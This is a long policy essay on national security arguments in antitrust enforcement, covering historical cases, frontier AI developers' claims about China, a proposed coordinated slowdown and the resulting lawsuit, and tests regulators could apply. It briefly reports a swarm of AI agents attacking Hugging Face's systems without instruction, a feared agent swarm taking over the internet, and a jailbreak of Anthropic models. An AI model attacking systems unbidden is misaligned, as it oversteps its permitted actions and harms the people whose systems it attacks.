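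The OECD's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026) separates claims about matters such as supply, reliability and innovation, which a competition authority can assess, from claims that rest on intelligence or geopolitical judgment. The latter may be true, but an antitrust agency has no good way to find out. Specific claims can also go untested. The Qualcomm declarations were fairly precise, but the remedy was overturned on appeal before anyone could observe its effects.

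### Wartime disruption and peacetime scale

Disruption claims in wartime did better than scale claims in peacetime. The wartime departments got their postponements, and Standard Oil and AT&T each got part of what they wanted. Of the five scale claims, three failed and none fully succeeded.

The European Commission also rejected a kind of scale argument in 2019, when it blocked a merger of Siemens's and Alstom's rail businesses. The companies had pointed to large Chinese suppliers. According to the OECD, the Commission found that those suppliers were unlikely to become credible bidders for European signalling contracts within five years.

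Several things besides the quality of the arguments could explain the difference:

- A disruption claim asks only for delay, which costs an official less than abandoning a case.
- The War and Navy Departments had a special procedure in 1942 that made their objections hard to overrule. The Defense Secretary lacked one during the Korean War.
- All three disruption claims date from 1942 to 1952, and at least four of the five scale claims from 2019 or later. The decline that O'Keefe found could therefore account for the whole difference.

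Other kinds of claim can succeed in peacetime. AT&T's integration claim succeeded only weeks before the Korean armistice, and its effect lasted for decades. In 2015, the Israeli government exempted offshore gas arrangements from competition law to secure a reliable domestic supply. Israel's Supreme Court accepted that security interest while acknowledging the harm to competition. According to the OECD, this is the only known use of the exemption power.

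### Safeguards short of abandoning the case

A modest safeguard often met the security concern. Bausch & Lomb kept its military patents in 1940, the 1956 decree let AT&T continue its defence work, and Judge Mehta allowed only companies that pose no security risk to access Google's search data. After the Bell breakup, a coordinating centre and priority calling replaced much of what the Pentagon had feared losing.

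These safeguards had drawbacks. The government had to supplement the Bell decree's single point of contact, and the armed forces paid more for service. A safeguard can also weaken the remedy, as the heavy filtering of Google's search data in Europe suggests.

Safeguards cannot answer every national security claim. An exemption for defence work does not address a claim like AT&T's, that defence depended on its integrated network. It would also have been hard to protect the oil companies from propaganda about a criminal trial without dropping the criminal charges.

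Permission for competitors to cooperate has worked better when it was narrow and open to review. The Defense Production Act lets American shipping companies plan together to carry military cargo, and successive government reviews have found that this has a limited effect on competition. In 2026 Australia's competition authority let fuel companies coordinate deliveries during a supply crisis but forbade them to coordinate prices. By contrast, many governments long allowed shipping lines to set terms jointly to keep transport reliable. The OECD reports that the lines used these arrangements to coordinate prices persistently, and the European Union and others eventually abolished them.

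Governments can also attach competition safeguards to a deal they approve for security reasons. South Korea did this in 2023, when Hanwha took over a naval shipbuilder. The parties argued that the government, as the only buyer, could prevent abuse, but the competition authority still required equal treatment of rivals and barriers to sharing rivals' information. The order that approved ULA contained similar terms, but NASA's contracts with SpaceX did far more to restore launch competition.

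### What the surviving records leave out

The claims in the table are not a representative sample of those officials heard. Most became public because a case reached court, Congress investigated, or a historian found them in an archive.

Suppose officials privately drop 30 cases after a security warning and bring another 10 to court, where the warning succeeds twice. Counting only the court cases gives a success rate of 20 per cent, but counting all 40 gives 80 per cent. For the same reason, the even split in the table may greatly understate how often these claims succeed.

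Missing records also affect the comparison between users and companies. Only a House inquiry revealed who drafted the 1953 letter, so companies may have drafted other letters that now look independent.

The table may make security claims look less accurate than they are, because the overruled warnings may have been the weakest and the best evidence may still be classified. It could also make them look more accurate, because departments and companies have little reason to publicise a claim that succeeded but later proved wrong.

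## What frontier AI developers now claim

As of December 2026, no competition authority has publicly sought to break up a frontier AI developer over its AI business. The closest attempts were the US cases against Google, which concerned search and advertising, although the Justice Department briefly proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Developers have therefore made their security claims in debates about regulation and about cooperation between rivals, where no judge has examined them.

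Antitrust enforcers have started to scrutinise generative AI (Barnett 2026), so far focusing mainly on developers' ties to the cloud companies that supply their computing power. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information their competitors lacked. Britain's competition authority examined the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

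The case for stronger action would improve if AI were a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Some economists and antitrust scholars think it may be. Training a frontier model is expensive but answering a question with it is cheap, much as a railroad costs a lot to build and little to run. More users may also bring more training data, which improves the models and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the comparison. If they are right, the country does not need a single giant to stay at the frontier, which weakens both the scale claim and the case for a breakup.

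### The lead over China

Facebook and Google warned that antitrust remedies would help China, but the newer developers have made the argument mostly about regulation. OpenAI wrote in its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI plan that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for federal relief from state AI laws. Anthropic sent the White House six recommendations. According to Semafor, the main ones were tighter security for AI models, export controls on chips and more energy.

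Anthropic's own evidence suggests that antitrust matters little to the American lead over China in AI. Testifying to the Senate for the company in December, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic benefits from export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, but the controls' effect on Huawei supports Chhabra's claim. If chips matter most, a government could regulate or even break up an American developer and still protect most of the lead.

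David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump appointed as his AI adviser, made the claim about regulation more bluntly. He wrote that an agency that tested and approved models would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" because China would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune (2026) quoted him in August, when he was arguing with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants more regulation.

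Amodei also relies on the rivalry with China. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down together, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed. He wrote that a Chinese lead would let Beijing "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says this argument is asserted more than demonstrated. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories and drones that use AI, and which country has the best model may change within a month. Amodei does not explain how large or lasting a lead would have to be to decide a war. Bauschard also notes that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that China's AI would obey Beijing.

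Bauschard's objection resembles the FTC's reply to the Defense Department over Qualcomm, when defense officials named a harm but gave no figures connecting it to the court's order. The objection is fair, though a forecast about a new weapon can be reasonable before anyone can measure the weapon's effects.

Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), makes a broader argument. Abiri says governments drop safety rules because they expect a durable lead, faster innovation and greater security, and that they are unlikely to get any of the three:

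- Leads do not last. The gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.
- Clear rules can speed innovation up, because they reduce uncertainty about liability.
- Deregulation makes every country less safe. It gives adversaries better tools for disinformation, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually leads companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

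The third point weakens the scale claim most, because a country that wins the race would still be exposed to accidents and misuse. The first point is less secure. Amodei says that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. If so, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it did when Abiri wrote. Abiri's argument also does not show that restraint would not disadvantage a country whose rival refuses to join in. Because of that risk, Amodei wants to limit the slowdown to the size of the lead.

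The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. IBM's history supports this, since other American firms led the next stage of the computer industry.

### Keeping models, computing and security together

A developer facing a breakup would probably say that its models, computing power and security staff must stay in one company. It could argue that a split would give thieves more places to steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). This argument barely appears in the developers' public documents, presumably because nobody has tried to split one of them. The nearest example is Google's evidence about the security of its Chrome browser.

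Anthropic and OpenAI would find it hard to make this claim about computing power, because both rent much of theirs from other companies. Google could make it more easily, because it designs its own AI chips and trains its models in its own data centres.

The security argument is more plausible. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, a policy that works only while one company controls access to the model. But a single owner does not guarantee good security. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to.

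### Agreeing to slow down

The coordination claim has attracted the most attention. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

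That September, Amodei (2026) went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, because AI was speeding up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

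His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

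Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government could mediate or grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals. Amodei's coordinated slowdown would give the developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The agreement is meant to remove the commercial penalty for caution, and an antitrust court would probably object to it for that reason. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that price competition endangered the public. A court could likewise refuse to consider the argument that competition over speed endangers the public.

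In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the main American car makers, alleging that they had agreed to slow the development of pollution controls. The case ended in a consent decree. But the car makers were accused of delaying something that would have made their product safer, while Amodei wants time for safety work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the essay but said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day its head of policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lehane did not expect to need a waiver, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). He pointed out that airlines may share sensitive safety information and that the Obama administration had assured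 companies they could share information about cyberattacks.

Lehane's examples are about sharing information. They would help companies that wanted to warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but not companies that wanted to agree on how fast to improve their models. Lehane and Amodei may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind.

### Responses to the request for an exemption

The administration was hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption would free existing ones from competing with each other. Attorney General Todd Blanche said he would not prejudge the question. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, a later Law360 article, described a request to Congress and federal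 regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (a "moat" is whatever protects a company from competitors). Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver, so the two sides may have been describing different requests.

Some smaller competitors agreed with Ferguson. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was in the lead when it asked everyone to slow down. An agreement that kept the leading companies in the same order would benefit the one in front, even if Amodei's fears were sincere.

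In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Anthropic's side answered these charges in a post on X, archived by The Code, saying that the company tries to make proposals that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones. The post cited California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's preferred slowdown would likewise limit only the best models and leave other companies free to catch up. That partly answers the objection about new entrants, but not the objection that customers would lose competition among the leaders. The leaders might also spend less on training while they earned money from existing models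 for longer.

Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could form a cartel, because they compete fiercely and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join one. The same problem would weaken a slowdown for safety. If Meta kept going, the companies that slowed down would lose customers and might achieve little.

Congress was more open to the idea than the administration. In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI safety from antitrust suits. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

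The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might forbid the agencies to weigh lost competition against safety.

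The agencies can already give such guidance. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to sue. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A former FTC general counsel noted in a comment for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, that the agencies had asked the public whether to replace their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

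Letters and guidelines do not bind private plaintiffs or the states. A company that feared a suit from its customers would need protection from Congress or an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Such an agreement would require the support of an administration that had called the request moat-digging.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

That fear was realistic. On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They asked for an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a larger group of customers, arguing that the slowdown had made their subscriptions less valuable.

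*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs alleged an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They also used Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

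The waiver request is weak evidence of an agreement, because a company that had agreed to nothing might also ask what the law allowed. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, since it confirms that the companies were already working together. But working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to reach the same decision separately, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed about pace.

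The plaintiffs did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also did not object to the developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They had a good legal reason not to object, because courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust liability, even when its purpose is to limit competition. The developers could therefore ask Congress together for a law that slowed them all down, but they might break the law by agreeing among themselves to the same slowdown.

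### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In most of the earlier cases the Defense Department and the company wanted the same thing, but in 2026 the department and Anthropic disagreed openly about what security required.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on the department's classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused, arguing among other things that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

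On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The designation would keep defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it respected similar limits.

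Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures because she thought the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law.

The administration intervened again in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick wrote on Techdirt that the administration acted because of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safety restrictions) and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it.

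Both sides in the Pentagon dispute had a reasonable claim to decide part of the question. Elected governments decide how to defend a country, and a contractor that set military policy would answer to nobody. But Anthropic knew more about where its models failed, and a supplier may normally refuse to sell for a use it considers unsafe. The department was able to buy from someone else, and it did. The designation went much further by threatening Anthropic's business with other customers.

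The dispute also weakens any claim that one AI developer is indispensable. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, though it allowed itself six months to stop using Claude. Weinberger's argument in 1981 depended on the fact that no other company could have replaced AT&T.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

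Amodei had sounded tougher in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The October bill was open to the opposite criticism, that its rules were not strict enough. Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because officials had acted against it twice that year without first going to court. But requiring the government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent could leave it unable to act until very late.

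The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Replacing stronger state laws with a weak federal one would reduce developers' obligations, which is close to what OpenAI requested in 2025, citing competition with China. States have also acted when federal officials would not, as with the HPE settlement.

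In an opinion article for The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, a critic accused Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would cement its market position. The leak let such critics and the wider public read Anthropic's draft while Congress was still considering what to do, whereas AT&T's drafting of the Defense Secretary's letter in 1953 stayed secret for about five years.

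### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The armed forces already use frontier models, as they used AT&T's network, and only a few American companies make them. In 1981 the Defense Department could not verify AT&T's data about its network, and today few people outside the developers can judge whether AI is speeding up AI development. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, but they would examine safety and would have no special knowledge of China's capabilities or of how a breakup would affect the American lead.

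The developers compete much more closely than AT&T or the rocket makers did, so losing or restructuring one would probably do less harm. Close competition also makes the coordination claim more plausible, because each company has reason to fear being overtaken if it stops to fix a problem.

The AI developers also want a different kind of cooperation. Wartime manufacturers pooled patents and plants to produce more, and the oil companies coordinated tankers to keep Europe supplied, whereas the AI developers want to cooperate in holding back their most important product. The nearest precedent is the Eisenhower administration's request that oil companies limit their imports.

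AI also changes faster than antitrust cases usually do. The IBM suit lasted thirteen years and the oil suit fifteen. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet covers March to September 2027, so anyone can soon check whether models have become that capable. If the companies slow down and no takeover happens, though, nobody will know whether the slowdown prevented one.

AT&T told the government that its network was too valuable to disturb, whereas Amodei says that his industry's products could become catastrophically dangerous. His argument gives the government a reason to regulate Anthropic as well as a reason to let it cooperate with its rivals. Because he invites regulation, his warning is more credible than a request for protection alone, but he is asking for protection too.

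## Tests regulators could apply to such claims

Officials have to decide how much to believe a warning that an antitrust case would endanger the country. American antitrust agencies already have a test for the benefits companies promise from mergers. Two proposals from November 2026 would add a separate assessment of national security.

### The standard for merger efficiencies

Companies that want to merge usually promise "efficiencies", such as lower costs or better products. The merger guidelines, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explain how they judge deals, set three main conditions for counting such a benefit:

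- It is specific to the merger, so the companies could not get it another way, for example through a contract.
- Outsiders can verify it.
- Buyers receive enough of it to prevent a loss of competition.

Some security claims meet these conditions better than others. When the Pentagon argued that United Launch Alliance (ULA) would make rockets more reliable, the government was the buyer and would benefit directly, and the FTC could check the argument against launch records. The savings that the Pentagon expected from the defence mergers of the 1990s met the conditions less well, because some would have happened without the mergers and auditors could not trace all of them into lower prices.

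Companies rarely meet the standard in court. The Justice Department writes that no court has ever found that efficiencies justified an otherwise anticompetitive merger. But few mergers reach court. Hovenkamp (2026) writes in *Antitrust and Mergers* that 15,000 to 25,000 American mergers occur each year, of which the agencies challenge fewer than 1 per cent. They challenged 32 in 2024. The agencies therefore judge most claims themselves, in private. They have reason to be sceptical, because finance chiefs cite savings as a motive for nearly 90 per cent of mergers.

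Some economists think the agencies are too sceptical. Blair and Liu (2025), in *Efficiencies in the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, criticise the current guidelines' treatment of efficiencies, including improvements in quality. ACT, an app industry group, reports in *MA Review in the AI Era* (2026) that the guidelines still stayed in place after the change of administration.

Even if it were true, a scale claim would fail the requirement that buyers benefit, because a lead over China benefits the whole country rather than a developer's customers in particular. The guidelines also apply to mergers, not breakups. In a breakup, a regulator could ask whether the separated companies could preserve the capability by contract. The telephone companies largely managed this after 1984, although they needed a government coordinating centre.

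### Claims that an antitrust agency can assess

The OECD would leave claims that rest on intelligence or geopolitics to the government and let antitrust agencies assess the rest. For a dominant company that defends a restriction on security grounds, the OECD suggests three questions:

1. What precise risk does the restriction address?
2. How does it reduce that risk in a way that also improves the market?
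3. Is it any broader than necessary in its scope, its duration or the companies it affects?

A phone maker that blocked other companies' app stores to keep out malicious software could answer these questions, but a developer that said a breakup would let China win probably could not answer the second.

Britain reviewed competition and national security separately in 2021, when the chip company Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The competition authority examined whether Nvidia could restrict their access to those designs, while the government opened its own inquiry on national security grounds. Nvidia abandoned the deal, so the government never had to reconcile opposing findings.

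The OECD acknowledges that the boundary between competition and security is hard to draw, because resilience and innovation matter to both. It also warns that some governments have no body to assess the claims that antitrust agencies cannot, which puts pressure on the agencies to deal with them. In the United States, for example, a committee reviews foreign takeovers and the Pentagon advises on defence mergers, but nobody is formally responsible for assessing how a domestic breakup would affect security.

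American courts have weighed such claims in cases about defence mergers. According to McLaughlin, they consider the government customer's opinion, its ability to reduce the risk by other means, and what Congress intended. It is easy to overestimate the customer's ability to protect itself. In 2022 the Justice Department tried to stop Booz Allen Hamilton from buying EverWatch, the only other company competing for a contract to model and simulate signals intelligence for the National Security Agency. The judge refused to block the deal, partly because the agency would cover the contractor's costs and set its reward, which the judge thought gave the agency control over profits. McLaughlin objects that a contractor can inflate its costs under such a contract. Judge Oberdorfer had reached the same view when he blocked the merger of Alliant and Olin in 1992.

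### Proposals for a separate security assessment

Pearl of CSIS published a proposal on 5 November covering antitrust action that affects basic technologies such as AI, chips and data centres. Before the government decided to act, security agencies would assess the consequences while the antitrust agencies did their usual analysis. Officials would use both assessments to decide whether and when to proceed and what remedy to seek.

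According to Huxiu, Pearl would require companies that invoke China to name the capability or infrastructure at risk and explain the causal chain linking it to the conduct or merger under challenge. Security officials would then check the claim independently. The anonymous accounts of HPE's value against Huawei would not have met this standard.

Huxiu points out that Pearl does not say how the two analyses would fit together or who would decide when they conflicted. It also notes that companies could claim a strategic loss in most enforcement cases, and that Pearl gives no concrete mechanism linking the size of a company's market to strategic capability. The last criticism is important because Pearl relies on that link when he argues that American companies need foreign customers to compete with Chinese ones.

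An assessment made before a suit can also miss later developments. The Justice Department sued Google over search in 2020 and asked for the sale of Chrome in 2024. An assessment before the suit could not have examined that remedy or the AI companies that had begun to threaten Google by 2024. Officials would need to repeat the assessment when the government proposed a remedy. An early assessment would also give a company a private hearing before its competitors and customers knew there was a case.

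In a CSIS report published on 23 November, Surnow recommends a two-test standard. It is meant to determine what an antitrust action would mean for security and whether that justifies moving beyond the consumer welfare standard, the principle that antitrust law should judge conduct by its effect on consumers. Keeping these questions separate is useful because an action could have real security effects that are too small to justify an exception.

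Officials could apply such a standard when deciding whether to sue. Judges would have much less room to use it, because under *Professional Engineers* courts may not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Congress would probably have to change the law before a security finding could serve as a defence at trial.

Any exception would also need a threshold, and EU law provides one possibility. According to a summary prepared for the OECD, a member state may invoke public security only to meet a real and serious danger to one of society's basic interests, and never for purely economic ends. European courts supervise governments' use of the exception. The ban on economic ends would exclude a claim that a company would lose sales abroad, unless the claim's supporters could show what else the country would lose.

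### Who decides when the analyses conflict

Romania has run separate competition and security reviews of foreign investment since 2022, and its competition authority accepts that they may reach different conclusions. Separate reviews work for a takeover because either one can stop it, but they cannot settle a dispute over a breakup when the antitrust agency wants to act and the security agency wants it to refrain.

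Under the wartime arrangement of 1942, the military prevailed unless the Attorney General appealed to the President. The military won most disputes because an Attorney General would not take every case to the White House. In 1981 Reagan heard the objections to the AT&T suit but left the decision to the Justice Department, so the suit continued.

The President is the best person to settle a serious conflict between security and competition, because the President is responsible for both and already controls the government's lawyers. But companies lobby Presidents too. To reduce the influence of lobbying, the government could let the antitrust case proceed unless the President ordered otherwise in writing and published the reasons. The order should name the capability at risk, so that Congress and voters could later judge whether the President was right.

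### A checklist in order

Based on the record of past claims, regulators could ask seven questions. The early ones take the least work to answer, and vague answers to them make the later ones hard to answer.

1. Who wrote the claim? AT&T drafted the letter that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed in 1953. A department that supports a company should disclose who wrote its statement, who supplied the data and whom it met. A company may be right about its own business, but then the department's signature adds little to the evidence.

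2. Which capability is at risk? HPE's supporters did not say what it could sell against Huawei only if it kept Juniper's wireless business. A useful claim names the capability, the people who rely on it and the part of the company that provides it.

3. By what mechanism would the harm occur? The departments that supported Qualcomm in 2019 set out each step of their argument but estimated neither the lost royalties nor the cancelled research. Each step in such an argument needs a figure, or at least a range.

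4. By when? In the tank ammunition case, Judge Oberdorfer could compare the companies' forecast of delay with an Army engineer's because both had estimated how long the work would take.

5. Would a narrower safeguard do? After the Bell breakup, a coordinating centre and priority calling met much of the Defense Department's concern. Officials should count what a safeguard would cost, since the armed forces also paid more and waited longer for new lines.

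6. What would concentration cost? The Pentagon conceded in 2006 that ULA would probably raise prices and reduce innovation. It did not mention that one of ULA's two rockets used a Russian engine. The estimate should include such dependence as well as higher prices, because a monopoly can itself be a security risk.

7. When will somebody review the claim? The Pentagon promised to give new rocket companies a chance every year, but the opening came about a decade late. The FTC had obtained spoken assurances about new competitors and left them out of its order. A written expiry date is safer, because supporters then have to ask for an extension. Agreements under the Defense Production Act work this way. The one that lets shipping companies plan military cargo together now runs until 2029.

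A company that cannot answer the second, third and fourth questions has given an antitrust agency nothing to assess. Its supporters can still take the matter to the President or Congress, who may act on a broader judgment and are accountable for it. If the company has good answers but a safeguard would deal with the problem, the agency should choose the safeguard. If no safeguard would, the agency can delay or change the remedy and set a date to review the decision.

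### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose the government wants to separate a frontier AI developer from its cloud business. The developer says it would lose 20 per cent of the computing power it uses for training, and that the United States would therefore lose its lead over China.

Assume that:

- The developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, with or without the separation.
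- The separation causes a single cut, after which growth continues at the same rate.
- The best Chinese developer is six months behind and also grows fourfold a year.
- Training compute alone determines how good a model is.

If the developer loses a share *s* of its compute, it has to wait until growth makes up the loss. The delay in months is:

delay = 12 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln 4

For a 20 per cent cut, *s* is 0.2 and the delay is 12 × 0.223/1.386, or about 1.9 months. The developer would keep a lead of about 4.1 months, so its claim that the country would lose the lead is wrong on these assumptions. A 50 per cent cut would delay the developer by six months and eliminate the lead.

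Other assumptions give different results:

| Change to the example | Delay in months | Remaining lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| The cut is 50 per cent | 6.0 | 0 |
| Compute grows only twofold a year | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Better algorithms add a further threefold gain each year | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Training also stops for three months during the separation | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| The developer's growth slows to threefold a year, measured after one year | 4.4 | 1.6 |
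| The same slowdown, measured after two years | 6.9 | None, as the rival is 0.9 ahead |

Slower growth after the separation is the biggest threat to the government's case, because the Chinese developer would then catch up after about 20 months, even though the initial cut was only 20 per cent. A regulator should therefore spend less time on the size of the cut and more on whether the separated developer could still raise money and buy chips as fast as before. The developer should have to provide evidence on this, such as its lenders' terms and its contracts for future chips.

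The answer also depends on the size of the existing lead. A cut of 1 − 4^(−*L*/12) would eliminate a lead of *L* months. That is about 29 per cent for a three-month lead and about 11 per cent for a one-month lead. The developer's claim would be right if the lead were less than 1.9 months. Estimates of the American lead are uncertain, so the regulator should ask for a range and check whether the conclusion changes within it.

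The assumption about algorithms could skew the estimate in either direction. If algorithms improve regardless of the cut, the delay is shorter. But developers need computing power to test new methods, and AI systems now do some of that work, so losing chips could slow the algorithms too, in which case the simple formula would understate the harm.

The claim also concerns the country's lead, not the developer's. If a second American developer were one month behind the first, the United States would keep a lead of at least five months over China whatever happened to the first, provided that the separation did not affect the second. The cloud business might also rent the missing chips to another American developer.

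A narrower safeguard might remove even the 1.9 months. The government could require the cloud business to supply the developer with the same amount of computing power for two years at market prices, while the developer arranged its own. Officials would compare the developer's compute with its forecast every six months. Even if the supply contract worked, the regulator would still have to weigh the disruption against the benefits of separation. The formula cannot make that comparison or show how much a lead of four months instead of six would matter in a war.

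### Classified evidence

Some claims will depend on intelligence that the government cannot publish. A paper for the OECD by a business group describes how such secrecy has weakened the review of takeovers. In 2025 the British High Court reviewed an order forcing the owner of FTDI, a chip company, to sell it. The judge called the government's stated reasons "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive", but upheld the order because the minister had reasons that the order did not disclose. When Hungary blocked an Austrian insurer from buying the Hungarian business of AEGON, another insurer, it said only that the deal violated its national security interest.

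Regulators cannot judge the strength of a claim's evidence from its secrecy. A secret 1953 warning that prosecuting the oil companies would help Soviet propaganda had little evidence behind it. The Justice Department's lawyers could answer that warning because they had read it, but in the HPE case the department's lawyers had no such document to answer.

The minimum safeguard is to give the antitrust agency's cleared staff the same evidence that the security agencies rely on. The government could publish the rest of the claim, including who made it, the general kind of capability it concerns and the date by which the harm should appear. Judges already approve unclassified summaries of secret documents in some criminal cases, and they could do the same here. The secret evidence could still mislead everyone who reads it, but its readers would include people with a reason to doubt it.

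### Capture of the assessor

An independent assessor can come to depend on the company it assesses, as the Defense Department depended on AT&T's data in 1981. A security agency might similarly depend on a frontier AI developer for data on its training costs.

Security officials have little reason to reject a company's warning that antitrust action would harm national security. The public will blame them if they dismiss the warning and a capability is lost, whereas customers may pay higher prices for years without knowing why if officials accept a false one. Former officials who work for the company may add to this bias, as critics say they do in defence mergers.

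The assessor should have its own engineers and money to pay outside experts. It should also ask the developer's competitors, suppliers and customers to check the developer's figures, though competitors may want the developer broken up. The Pentagon gathers conflicting opinions from its own offices before it takes a position on a merger. Publishing the dissenting opinions, or giving them to the judge in private, would show whether the official position hid a serious dispute.

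Antitrust officials have biases too. A lawyer who has spent five years on a case may not want to hear that its remedy would harm the country. This is a reason to have security officials write the assessment and antitrust officials reply to it, rather than have one side do both.

### Errors in both directions

According to the Network Law Review, a government can use industrial policy as a pretext for protecting inefficient companies, but antitrust enforcement that ignores global competition may under some conditions defeat its own purpose.

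The cost of each mistake affects how much proof officials should demand. Let *H* be the harm to security if the warning is right and the government goes ahead anyway. Let *C* be the cost of leaving the company alone, including any harm that its monopoly does to security. If *p* is the probability that the warning is right, the government should give way when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

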